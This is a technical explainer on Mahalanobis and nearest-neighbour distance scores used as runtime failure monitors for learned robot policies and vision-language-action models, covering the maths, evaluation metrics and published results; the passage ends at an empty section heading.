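# Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance scores for detecting anomalies in learned robot policies

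## What does a distance score measure in a robot policy?

A robot policy is a program that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next movements. A learned policy is a neural network that engineers train on examples instead of writing the rules by hand. Learned policies can fold towels, close boxes and wipe up spills. They also fail, sometimes abruptly, and when they do, the robot can break things or hurt someone. Researchers therefore build runtime monitors, small programs that run alongside the policy and raise an alarm when an attempt seems to be going wrong.

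A distance score is one of the simplest signals for monitoring a learned robot policy. Engineers store the network's internal activations from successful runs. While the robot works, the monitor computes how far the current activations are from the stored ones and treats a large distance as a warning. The score measures how unfamiliar the current activations are compared with the stored ones. Most of the disagreement about these scores is over whether unfamiliarity indicates failure.

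### From demonstration to embedding

Most of these policies are trained by imitation learning. A human operator guides the robot through a task while a computer logs every camera image, joint position and command. Each logged success is called a demonstration. Training then adjusts the network until its output for each logged observation is close to what the operator did. The number of demonstrations varies widely. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, trained one policy to push a chair under a table from 15 demonstrations and another to push a T-shaped block into place from 200. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are among the policies trained on the most demonstrations. They take a written instruction along with the images, and one network can perform many tasks. Developers usually start from a model pretrained on internet images and text, then train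 it further on robot data.

Take a robot arm with such a policy and the instruction "put the cup in the box". At each query the policy receives the current images, the joint positions and the instruction. The early layers of the network, the encoder, condense all this into a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, and the later layers compute the movement from that list. The list is the embedding. (Engineers also use the word for activations from other layers, so it always pays to ask which layer a paper means.)

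The embedding as a whole holds information such as "cup" or "gripper closed", though no single entry need represent either. In *Progress Probes P^2*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear function to the activations of π0.5, a widely used VLA, and could estimate roughly how much of a task remained. So the embedding changes as the task progresses. It lies in one region while the robot reaches for the cup and in another while the robot holds the cup over the box.

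At each query, the policy outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, and the robot executes the first part before the next query. On the chair task, Agia's policy predicted 16 actions at a time and the robot executed 4. The monitor gets a new embedding at each query, so it also runs once per query. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, from the first query to success or time-out.

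### How the robot ends up somewhere new

Training covers the states that the operator visited, but the robot's own actions can take it to others. If the gripper arrives a centimetre too far to the left and pinches the cup by its rim, the next images show a cup hanging at an angle that appears in no demonstration. The policy's next chunk of actions is then partly a guess, and a bad guess moves the robot further from the training data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, illustrates this process with a misaligned grasp. The mismatch between training states and the states the robot actually meets is usually called distribution shift, and the growing error that results is called compounding error.

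How much errors compound depends on the setting. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from earlier results in which error grows exponentially with task length, and gives conditions under which action chunks prevent this. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the common intuition that longer chunks mean fewer queries and so fewer chances to make a mistake. Shift can also have external causes, and Agia lists changes in lighting, in an object's shape or position, and in the wording of the instruction among those that disrupt current VLAs.

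Successful rollouts also drift a little from the training demonstrations. Agia tested a different monitor, which checks whether successive action chunks agree, and set its alarm threshold using the demonstrations instead of the policy's own successful rollouts. False alarms rose significantly, which Agia attributes to distribution shift.

Tang and Zhi (2026) point out in *AutoIntervene* that a chunking policy can leave the region covered by its demonstrations and still produce smooth action chunks that no longer fit the scene. The robot's motion may therefore look normal, which is a good reason to check the embedding as well as the actions.

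### The score and the choices behind it

Write $e_t$ for the embedding at time $t$ and $R$ for the reference set, the stored embeddings of normal behaviour. The score is a distance between them, and the alarm goes off the first time the score reaches a threshold $h$:

$$s_t = d(e_t, R), \qquad t_{\text{det}} = \min\{t : s_t \ge h\}.$$

To illustrate with invented numbers, the score in the cup scene might stay near 2 while the arm reaches out and rise to 2.5 as the gripper closes. When the cup tilts, the score jumps to 6, above the threshold of 4, and the robot stops before the cup falls. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, give failure detectors the same general form and note that the score need not be a probability. A distance of 6 does not correspond to any particular chance of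 failure and can only be interpreted by comparing it with the distances that normal runs produce.

Any such monitor comes down to four choices:

- Which embedding. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, read the activations just before the network's final layer, one vector for each action in the chunk. Agia read the output of the policy's visual encoder and, for comparison, the output of CLIP, an off-the-shelf image network with no robot training.
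- Which reference set. It can hold demonstrations or successful rollouts, and it can pool every moment of the task or keep only the moments that match the current one. Seligmann and colleagues used the data on which they had fine-tuned the policy. Agia used 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task.
- Which distance. The Mahalanobis score summarises the reference set as one bell-shaped cloud and measures from its centre, allowing for the cloud's spread in each direction. The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) score keeps every stored point and measures to the closest few.
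- Which alarm rule. The monitor can react to a single step, as in the work of Seligmann and colleagues, or add up the distances since the start of the rollout, as in Agia's. The threshold usually comes from successful runs, often through conformal prediction, a statistical recipe for limiting false alarms.

Two papers can both report a "Mahalanobis distance" and differ on everything else in this list, so their numbers are often not comparable.

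Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) argue in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that anomalies in the policy's own embedding space are more indicative of failure than anomalies in the raw observations, since the policy computes its actions from the embedding. That seems right, but embeddings from a different encoder may still work better. On a simulated box-closing task with boxes of familiar size, Agia's score detected every failure with CLIP embeddings and only a quarter of them with the policy's own. The policy failed in 9% of those runs, so the comparison rests on few failures.

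### What the method saves, and what it assumes

The main advantage of a distance score is that nobody has to collect failures. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, describe how a single policy for putting a square on a peg failed in several ways. The square slipped out early or late, landed at various tilts, or never left the table. Staging enough examples of each failure is slow and sometimes dangerous, and a classifier trained on them may still miss a new kind.

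A distance score also needs no second neural network. Seligmann and colleagues compared their Mahalanobis score with two alternatives that train an extra network on the same activations. Preprocessing took about 70 minutes for the Mahalanobis score and 153 and 183 minutes for the alternatives. On average, the alternatives did no better when judged on precision and speed together.

Computing the distance at run time adds very little computation, because the policy already computes the activations. On one graphics card, the full detector of Seligmann and colleagues (the distance plus a check on action consistency) raised the time per query from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5 and from 136 to 139 for a smaller VLA, X-VLA. By contrast, Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for a monitor that samples 256 action chunks and compares them. Building the reference set from training data requires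 access to that data, which the developers of a VLA may not release.

Distance scores are useful only if unfamiliar internal states coincide with failure. Xu and colleagues give the standard argument that a failed rollout lies outside the training distribution because demonstrations are successes. A monitor based on these scores will miss failures that look familiar and raise false alarms on successes that look unfamiliar.

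*SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection across many tasks, offers some direct evidence of a link between distance and failure. It plots a VLA's embeddings on ten simulated tasks. Embeddings from failing rollouts gather in one region whatever the task, and one rollout enters that region when the robot drops a pot. But the plot is a two-dimensional projection of a kind that distorts distances, so it is stronger evidence that failures look different than that they lie far away.

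Agia calls embedding distances "not policy aware" because they depend on how unusual the state is, not on how the policy behaves there. A score can therefore stay low when the task fails or rise when it succeeds. If there are two cups on the table and the robot packs the wrong one with ordinary movements, every embedding may look normal. Seligmann and colleagues concede that their detector can miss a policy that ignores its instruction or simply stops. Conversely, a new tablecloth shifts the embedding and may raise the score, even though the robot still puts the cup in the box. Römer and colleagues object to pure novelty detectors for this reason. *SAFE* argues that treating new as failed is especially restrictive for VLAs, because people deploy them precisely to handle new tasks.

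### How to grade a detector

Evaluation uses a set of rollouts labeled as successes or failures. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failed rollouts in which the alarm goes off at any point, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of successful rollouts in which it never goes off. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. Precision is the share of alarms that come from failed rollouts.

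Suppose the cup robot makes 100 attempts and fails 20. The monitor raises an alarm in 15 of the failures and in 8 of the 80 successes. We can compare it with two detectors that nobody would use in practice.

| Measure | Cup monitor | Alarm in every rollout | Alarm in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| TNR | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.825 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
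| Precision | 0.65 | 0.20 | undefined |

Plain accuracy flatters the silent detector because most attempts succeed, which is why papers prefer the balanced version.

When Agia changed the size of the boxes in the box-closing task, the detector using the Mahalanobis score on the policy's own embeddings had a TPR of 1.00 and a TNR of 0.00. It raised an alarm in every rollout, including the 41% in which the policy still closed the box, so its alarms could not help an operator tell successes from failures.

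TPR and TNR depend on the threshold. A TNR of 0.00 can mean that the score does not separate successes from failures, or only that the threshold is badly placed. The area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) distinguishes these cases. The curve plots the TPR against the false alarm rate (one minus the TNR) at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Some authors rank whole rollouts and others rank single moments. Bhardwaj and colleagues report both, ranking each rollout by its highest score. The two results can differ because a failed rollout is mostly normal behaviour. In an example from *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot grasps a carrot properly and goes wrong only when placing it in the bowl.

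The area under the precision-recall curve similarly summarizes precision and recall (another name for the TPR) across all thresholds. Random scores get an area roughly equal to the failure rate, so a value of 0.80 is impressive for a policy that fails 20% of the time but about chance level for one that fails 80% of the time.

Detection time is how long the robot has been running when the alarm goes off in a failed rollout. An alarm that is always on would have the shortest detection time, so the measure is misleading on its own. In Agia's experiment with resized boxes, the useless score had the shortest detection time of any method, 1.59 seconds into a task with a 24-second limit. Seligmann and colleagues deal with this by plotting detection time against precision and by setting the detection time of a missed failure to the full length of the episode.

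A correct alarm may still come after the damage is done. Podolinsky and colleagues criticise earlier work for reporting ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy without checking whether alarms came in time. In each failed rollout, they mark the moment when the policy makes an obvious mistake or stalls badly enough to need help, and they count an alarm as correct only if it comes by then. Seligmann and colleagues do not mark such a moment because their robots may retry. If a cup slips and the robot picks it up again, then drops it for good, any choice of failure time is somewhat arbitrary.

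## How is the Mahalanobis score computed, and what does it assume?

The Mahalanobis score accounts for the spread of the reference set by giving more weight to displacements in directions where the embeddings vary little. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of anomaly detectors for agents that learn by trial and error, credits the distance to a 1936 paper by the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis.

### From a cloud of points to a distance

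Suppose the reference set holds $N$ embeddings $z_1, \dots, z_N$, each a list of $d$ numbers. Before deployment, a program computes their mean and their covariance matrix:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top.$$

The mean marks the centre of the cloud. The covariance matrix is a $d \times d$ table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number, and every other entry records how two of the numbers vary together. The program then inverts the matrix and stores the result. At run time the monitor takes the current embedding $e$ and computes

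$$M^2(e) = (e-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e-\mu).$$

Seligmann and colleagues use $M^2$, while *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) uses its square root, $M$. Both rank embeddings the same way, but the choice matters for a monitor that adds up distances over a rollout, as Agia's does, because squaring gives one very large distance more weight in the sum.

The role of the inverse is easier to see after turning the axes. Every covariance matrix has $d$ perpendicular principal directions, along which the data are uncorrelated. Write $\sigma_j^2$ for the variance of the reference set along direction $j$, and $l_j$ for the displacement of $e$ from the mean along it. The score then becomes a plain sum:

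$$M^2(e) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{l_j^2}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

So the Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance after dividing each principal coordinate by its standard deviation.

Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated dimensions, centred on zero, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. In the cup scene, the wide axis might follow the cup's position on the table, which varied a lot between demonstrations, and the narrow axis its tilt in the gripper, which hardly varied. A shift of 2 along the wide axis gives $M^2 = 2^2/4 = 1$, so $M = 1$. The same shift along the narrow axis gives $M^2 = 2^2/0.25 = 16$, so $M = 4$. The Euclidean distance is 2 in both cases, so it would not distinguish a cup in a slightly unusual place from a cup about to fall.

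### Regularisation and its price

The inverse exists only if the variance is above zero in every principal direction, and often it isn't. $N$ embeddings spread out in at most $N-1$ directions around their mean, so a reference set with no more embeddings than dimensions always leaves some directions with no variance at all. A large set usually has directions with almost none, since successive frames of a demonstration look alike and many entries of an embedding move together. Dividing by a variance close to zero turns a trace of numerical noise into a huge distance. (Estimates from few samples are also inaccurate, which is a separate problem.)

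The usual remedy is to add a small constant $\lambda$ to every variance, replacing $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each term of the sum becomes $l_j^2/(\sigma_j^2+\lambda)$. Lyu and colleagues and Seligmann and colleagues both do this, and *OOD-RL-Bench* adds the same constant for covariance matrices that are hard to invert.

Adding 0.75 to both variances in the example raises them from 4 and 0.25 to 4.75 and 1. The shift along the wide axis now scores 0.92 instead of 1, while the shift along the narrow axis scores 2 instead of 4. Lowering the alarm threshold recovers only part of this loss, because normal scores fall by a smaller factor. A typical normal embedding (the root mean square over the reference set) scored 1.41 before the change and scores 1.05 after it, so the tilted cup's score drops from 2.8 times the typical score to 1.9 times. Regularisation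 weakens the score most in the narrow directions, where the Mahalanobis distance improves on the Euclidean one. As $\lambda$ grows, the ranking approaches the Euclidean ranking.

A tiny constant avoids that loss but makes the score very sensitive to small shifts in directions where the training data never varied. Seligmann and colleagues recommend $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, just enough to make the matrix invertible. With that value, a shift of only 0.01 in such a direction adds $0.0001/10^{-6} = 100$ to $M^2$. Depending on the network, the shift may be an early sign of trouble or irrelevant, but the formula gives the same score either way.

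### The Gaussian assumption

If the reference embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in $d$ dimensions), ranking embeddings by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are, because the logarithm of the Gaussian's density equals a constant minus $M^2/2$. *OOD-RL-Bench* lists a weaker requirement, that the data be roughly elliptical.

Robot embeddings can break both conditions because they move from one region to another as the task progresses. Suppose that along one direction, half of the reference embeddings come from reaching for the cup and lie near $-3$, and half come from holding it and lie near $+3$, each group with a standard deviation of 0.3. The pooled mean is 0 and the pooled standard deviation is about 3, so normal embeddings score about 1. An embedding at 0, where there are no demonstration embeddings, scores 0 and so looks more normal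 than any of the reference embeddings. Yet it is 10 standard deviations from the mean of either group.

*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), a study of humanoid robots for shops, describes a monitor that models the data with several Gaussians instead of one (a Gaussian mixture) and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest one. Its embeddings come from the part of the VLA GR00T that encodes the robot's joint configuration. The monitor also checks each joint separately against the training data, because a single distance doesn't identify which joint is out of place.

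The evidence on whether a single Gaussian is good enough is mixed. Lyu and colleagues compared a single Gaussian with a mixture and a nearest-neighbour score on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated household tasks, and took the result as support for the single Gaussian. On the same benchmark, using embeddings from the VLA OpenVLA, Park and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis score performed much worse than a nearest-neighbour score, with a balanced accuracy of 0.67 against 0.76 on tasks covered by the detector's reference data. The two teams read different activations, which may explain the disagreement. Agia also tried alternatives in the policy's own embedding space and found the Mahalanobis distance the most stable.

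Lyu and colleagues fitted one Gaussian, without any labels, to activations of π0, the predecessor of π0.5. The average ROC-AUC was 0.98 on simulated tasks that differ in the object to be handled, but 0.56, barely above chance, on tasks that differ in the spatial layout. A classifier trained on failures and the learned density model of Xu and colleagues did no better on the spatial tasks, at 0.55 and 0.54, so the low score is more likely due to the activations holding little information about those failures than to the Gaussian.

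If the Gaussian assumption does hold, $M^2$ for normal embeddings follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. For a 1,024-dimensional embedding, normal values of $M^2$ are typically within about 45 of 1,024, so $M$ is about 32. Almost no normal embedding lies near the centre of the cloud. A raw distance of 32 can therefore be ordinary, and distances from embeddings of different sizes are not comparable.

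Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set their alarm threshold directly from the chi-squared distribution. Their policies played Atari video games, and the detector had to identify noisy frames, maliciously altered frames and frames from other games. This threshold requires no calibration rollouts, but it is accurate only if the data are Gaussian even in the far tails, which is a strong assumption. The robot monitors of Lyu and colleagues and Seligmann and colleagues instead take their thresholds from observed scores.

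Zhang and colleagues also changed the fit in two ways that other users of the score may want to borrow. One is to compress the embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the $k$ directions of largest variance and drops the rest. They did this for speed, and it also removes the directions that make the matrix hard to invert. But an anomaly in a dropped direction no longer affects the score. In the two-number example, keeping one component keeps the cup's position and drops its tilt, so the tilted cup scores 0, compared with 2 under regularisation.

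The other change guards against bad data in the reference set. A single stray point can inflate a variance and hide later anomalies. If 99 reference points along the narrow axis have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, adding one point at 10 raises the estimated standard deviation to 1.11 and moves the mean to 0.1, so the tilted cup at 2 scores 1.7 instead of 4. The minimum covariance determinant method searches for the subset of a chosen size that fills the smallest volume, and computes the mean and covariance from only that subset. When Zhang and colleagues mixed corrupted frames into the reference data, the robust fit matched the ordinary one or did clearly better.

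Robot demonstrations are cleaner than that, since an operator has usually checked them. Successful rollouts of the policy are messier, and some include a slip followed by a second, successful grasp. A robust fit may treat these slips as outliers and raise an alarm the next time one occurs. These alarms are useful to an operator who wants to know about every slip, but a nuisance if the operator only wants to know about failed tasks.

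### What image classifiers have that policies lack

The modern use of the score began with image classification. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) computes the mean activation $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ in a trained classifier and estimates one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The score of a new image is the squared distance from its activation $e$ to the nearest class mean, $\min_c\,(e-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(e-\mu_c)$.

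Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption with a link between Gaussians and the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns its outputs into class probabilities. If each class is a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same shape, the quadratic term $e^\top\Sigma^{-1}e$ cancels when Bayes' rule compares two classes. This leaves a linear function of $e$, which is the form of a softmax classifier, so features trained for a softmax might well be Gaussian. They don't have to be, though, since a softmax can also classify perfectly on features that are far from Gaussian. As empirical support, they showed that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was as accurate as the softmax.

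The plain Mahalanobis score did worse in their detection tests than is often remembered. In one test, a classifier trained on ten categories of small photographs had to reject pictures of house numbers, with the threshold set so that 95% of familiar images passed. The plain score caught 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for the classifier's own confidence and 86.6% for ODIN, the best earlier method. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN only with additions. Nudging each image slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it raised the figure to 92.3%, combining scores from several layers raised it to 91.5%, and doing both raised it to 96.4%. The nudge needs a backward pass through the network for every input, which is a lot of computation for a robot, and neither Lyu and colleagues nor Seligmann and colleagues use it. Both groups also use only a single layer, so their methods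 are based on the plain score.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) examines why the score does badly on unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones. It splits $M^2$ into contributions from each principal direction, using a classifier trained on 100 categories of photographs and tested on ten others. The 120 directions with the largest variance separated familiar from unfamiliar images. Each remaining direction contributed about the same amount for both kinds of image, but there were so many of them that their total obscured the difference.

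This can happen in a robot policy whose embedding has 1,024 directions. Under the chi-squared distribution, $M^2$ then has a standard deviation of about 45 on normal inputs. A failure that moves the embedding by 5 standard deviations in a single direction adds about 25, too little to stand out from that variation. The same shift in each of ten directions adds 250, which is easy to detect.

The remedy of Ren and colleagues is the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a background term:

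$$\mathrm{RM}_c(e) = M_c^2(e) - M_0^2(e).$$

Here $M_c$ is the distance to class $c$, and $M_0$ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without labels. In feature directions where the classes do not differ, the two Gaussians are almost the same, so their contributions cancel. In the photograph test, ROC-AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.81.

The method doesn't carry over directly to robot policies, which have no classes. With one class, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are the same, so the relative distance is zero for every embedding. The method therefore needs a substitute for class labels. Zhang and colleagues used the actions of their game-playing policies, a short list of button presses, and fitted a separate mean and covariance for each action. Robot commands are continuous, so they can't be listed this way. The mixture components in *Closing the Lab-to-Store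 Gap* could serve as classes instead, as could tasks or phases of a task.

It is also unclear how much the relative distance would help. Ren and colleagues found that the plain distance performed much better once they had fine-tuned a pretrained network on the familiar data. For one large image model, the plain distance then reached 0.94 on the photograph test and the relative one 0.93. On a genomics task, however, the relative distance kept a wide lead, 0.72 against 0.56. The VLAs that researchers monitor are usually fine-tuned too, but to predict actions, and it is an open question whether that training removes uninformative directions as well as classification training does.

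Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found a different fault, in the lengths of activation vectors. The lengths of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors hardly vary, but in many image classifiers the activation lengths varied far more than a Gaussian allows, both within a class and between classes. Long vectors received high scores and short vectors low ones, whether or not the image was familiar. Simple synthetic images, such as a plain black one, often produced short vectors and so passed as normal.

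Müller and Hein fix this by first dividing each embedding by its length, so that only its direction counts. They tested 44 image models at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, and the average share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. On the three models they highlight, the plain score failed between 5 and 14 of 17 tests with artificial noise images, while the normalised score failed none. Normalisation did not help, or made the score slightly worse, on some vision transformers with a particular training recipe, whose embeddings already had well-behaved lengths.

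This correction needs no labels, so anyone can apply it to a robot policy by changing one line of code. The black-image result is also relevant to robots, since a covered or broken camera produces a similar image. But when the monitor reads the activations just before a linear output layer, the length of the activation vector directly scales the output, and dividing by it discards that information. Before adopting the correction, it makes sense to plot the scores of successful rollouts against the lengths of their embeddings. If the two rise together, the fault that Müller and Hein describe is probably present.

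### A Mahalanobis score built for VLAs

Seligmann and colleagues cite both corrections but note that both are limited to classification. Their score instead addresses two ways modern VLAs differ from classifiers. The policy outputs a whole chunk of actions, and the network computes that chunk from random noise.

The randomness comes from flow matching, which π0.5 and X-VLA use to generate actions. The policy starts with a chunk of random numbers and adjusts it step by step into a chunk of actions. At each step, the network's activations depend on the observation, the step's position in the process and the current, still noisy chunk. Two queries with identical camera images therefore produce different embeddings, and a distance computed from these embeddings would partly measure the noise.

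Feeding in the same noise every time solves this problem only at the first denoising step. There the action chunk is pure noise whatever the scene, so any single draw is equally plausible for all observations. At later steps the partly denoised chunk depends on the observation, so a fixed chunk would be plausible for some scenes and implausible for others, and the mismatch would raise the anomaly score. Seligmann and colleagues therefore draw one noise sample, reuse it for every observation, and read the activations at the first step. This takes one extra pass through the network, which can run in parallel with the normal computation of the action. They tested the idea on a learned novelty score, not on the Mahalanobis distance. That score's area under the precision-recall curve on π0.5 fell from 0.73 to 0.49 when they used random noise and activations from all steps instead.

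At that step, the layer before the output holds one vector of 1,024 numbers for each action in the chunk, 20 vectors for π0.5 and 30 for X-VLA. The detector fits a separate mean $\mu_p$ and covariance $\Sigma_p$ for each position $p$ in the chunk. Writing $f_p(o_t)$ for the vector at position $p$ given observation $o_t$, the score is

$$s_t = \max_{p}\; \big(f_p(o_t)-\mu_p\big)^\top \big(\Sigma_p+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\big(f_p(o_t)-\mu_p\big).$$

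The experiments favour fitting a separate Gaussian at each position over fitting one for all positions. On a toy-kitchen task with X-VLA, separate Gaussians raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.67 to 1.00, and on a drawer task with π0.5 they raised it from 0.43 to 0.69. The smallest improvement was from 0.70 to 0.73, on block stacking with π0.5. One conjecture is that separate fits help because actions further in the future are harder to predict and may need different features. The same linear layer turns every vector into an action, but the vectors can still differ in ways that this layer ignores.

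Because the score is the maximum over positions, one strange position is enough to raise it. If 19 positions had an ordinary value of 1,024 and one had 1,400, the average would be 1,043, which is well within normal variation, while the maximum would be 1,400. The score needs no smoothing over time, which helps it react early.

The tests covered six real tasks with one robot arm setup. Besides the kitchen, drawer and block tasks, the robot stacked cups, balanced one T-shaped piece on another, and put a cup of the requested colour into a toy mixer. Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned both VLAs on 100 demonstrations per task and ran about 80 rollouts per policy on most tasks. Roughly 50 of these began from familiar layouts and 30 from altered ones, with changes such as objects moved further than in training or coloured differently. Every rollout ran to its time limit, even after a success, so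 that a detector could not identify failures from episode length alone.

The Mahalanobis score was compared with a second score, action consistency. This measures how much each new chunk of actions differs from the unexecuted part of the previous one, relative to the robot's speed, and smooths the result over time. The full detector raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. The table gives the areas under the precision-recall curves, where the chance level is the failure rate.

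| Task, policy | Failure rate | Mahalanobis | Action consistency | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen, X-VLA | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
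| Kitchen, π0.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| T pieces, X-VLA | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| T pieces, π0.5 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer, X-VLA | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mixer, π0.5 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The Mahalanobis score does better than chance in all twelve rows, but action consistency does better than the Mahalanobis score in seven of them and worse in three. Combining the two gives steadier results than using either alone, though on blocks and in the kitchen with π0.5 an operator would have done much better with action consistency alone. The high areas under the curve for the T pieces are less impressive than they look, because most of those attempts fail.

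The case for the Mahalanobis score rests more on speed. Seligmann and colleagues combine precision and detection time into one area, where lower is better. On the T pieces with π0.5, the Mahalanobis score gets 0.10 and action consistency gets 0.12, although both have a precision-recall area of 0.95. On the drawer with X-VLA, the values are 0.19 and 0.33. The two signals also catch different failures. Action consistency works when an unfamiliar scene makes the robot move jerkily. The Mahalanobis score is better when the policy keeps repeating a failed movement or falls back on a default motion unrelated to the scene, because the policy's plans then agree with one another.

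A larger test used LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that perturbs standard household tasks, with more than 2,300 rollouts for each of four task suites. For X-VLA, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.87 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.96 for action consistency, and the Mahalanobis score was again faster (0.20 against 0.27). But for π0.5, the Mahalanobis score had a smaller area (0.64 against 0.75) and was slower (0.52 against 0.46).

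The 0.62 for π0.5 in the kitchen is the least reliable result in the table. It is an average over three draws of the fixed noise sample, applied to the same rollouts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 0.82. With a failure rate of 0.53, that interval includes scores worse than chance. The two learned scores that Seligmann and colleagues computed from the same activations were just as unstable there, which suggests that the activations, not the distance, are the cause. This instability weakens the method's main advantage, that it needs no failure data, because the developer must choose a noise sample before deployment and cannot easily check that choice without failed rollouts.

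Those two learned scores are the best available check on the Gaussian assumption in this setting, because neither relies on it. Random network distillation trains one network to imitate another with random weights and treats a large imitation error as a sign of novelty. logpZO trains a flow model that maps an embedding back to noise and treats an improbable noise vector as a warning. For X-VLA, the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the six real tasks, was 0.92 for random network distillation, 0.90 for logpZO and 0.91 for the Mahalanobis score. For π0.5, the corresponding averages were 0.73, 0.76 and 0.72. On individual tasks, the Mahalanobis score was sometimes much better than the learned scores and sometimes much worse. Using a Gaussian per position seems to lose little on average, and it doesn't require a training run.

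Precision-recall areas do not depend on a chosen threshold, so a score that ranks rollouts fairly well can still yield a monitor that almost never raises an alarm. Seligmann and colleagues set thresholds by conformal prediction from 20 successful rollouts per task, aiming for a false alarm rate of 5%. With X-VLA, the Mahalanobis score then caught 100% of failures in the kitchen and 96% on the drawer, but only 7% on blocks. With π0.5, it caught 61% on the drawer, 3% on blocks and 1% in the kitchen. They point out that a single unusual rollout among the 20 can raise the threshold considerably.

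The full detector adds only a few milliseconds per query and uses less than half a percent more memory. Preparing it takes one run of the policy over its fine-tuning data, plus about three minutes of other work.

Seligmann and colleagues found that in some rollouts the activations stayed close to the training data while the plans became erratic, and only action consistency raised an alarm. In others, neither signal raised an alarm until late, if at all. They expect the detector to miss failures in which both activations and actions stay consistent, as when a policy confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

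Both cases follow from how the reference set is built. They had trained their policies to return to a home position after finishing and stay there, so the reference set contains many embeddings of a motionless robot, and a robot that gives up early may look much like one that has finished. For the mixer task, one reference set includes demonstrations with cups of two colours. A robot that was told to take the yellow cup and smoothly takes the lilac one is therefore doing something that appears many times in the reference set. For such failures they suggest adding a vision-language model that judges whether the robot is following the instruction.

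## How does the nearest-neighbour score work?

The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) score depends only on an embedding's distances to the closest few stored embeddings, so it makes no assumption about the overall shape of the reference set. An embedding scores low if it lies close to several stored embeddings of normal behaviour, even when those form separate clusters that no single Gaussian fits.

### Definition and variants

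Let $r_1(e) \le r_2(e) \le \dots \le r_N(e)$ be the sorted distances from the current embedding $e$ to the $N$ reference embeddings. Researchers use either the distance to the $k$-th neighbour or the mean over the first $k$:

$$s_{\text{kth}}(e) = r_k(e), \qquad s_{\text{mean}}(e) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j(e).$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour to detect unfamiliar images. *SAFE* and Park and colleagues instead average the distances to all $k$ nearest neighbours. Sun and colleagues tried both and found them about equally good, so the choice seems to matter little.

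The distance itself can be Euclidean or cosine. The cosine distance between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, $1 - u^\top v / (\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$, so it ignores their lengths. The embeddings $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ are 5 apart in Euclidean distance and 0 apart in cosine distance. If the program first divides every embedding by its length, the two measures nearly coincide, because for unit vectors

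$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,u^\top v = 2 \times \text{cosine distance}.$$

They then pick the same neighbours and rank embeddings identically by the $k$-th distance. What the engineer really decides is whether length should count.

### One stray frame

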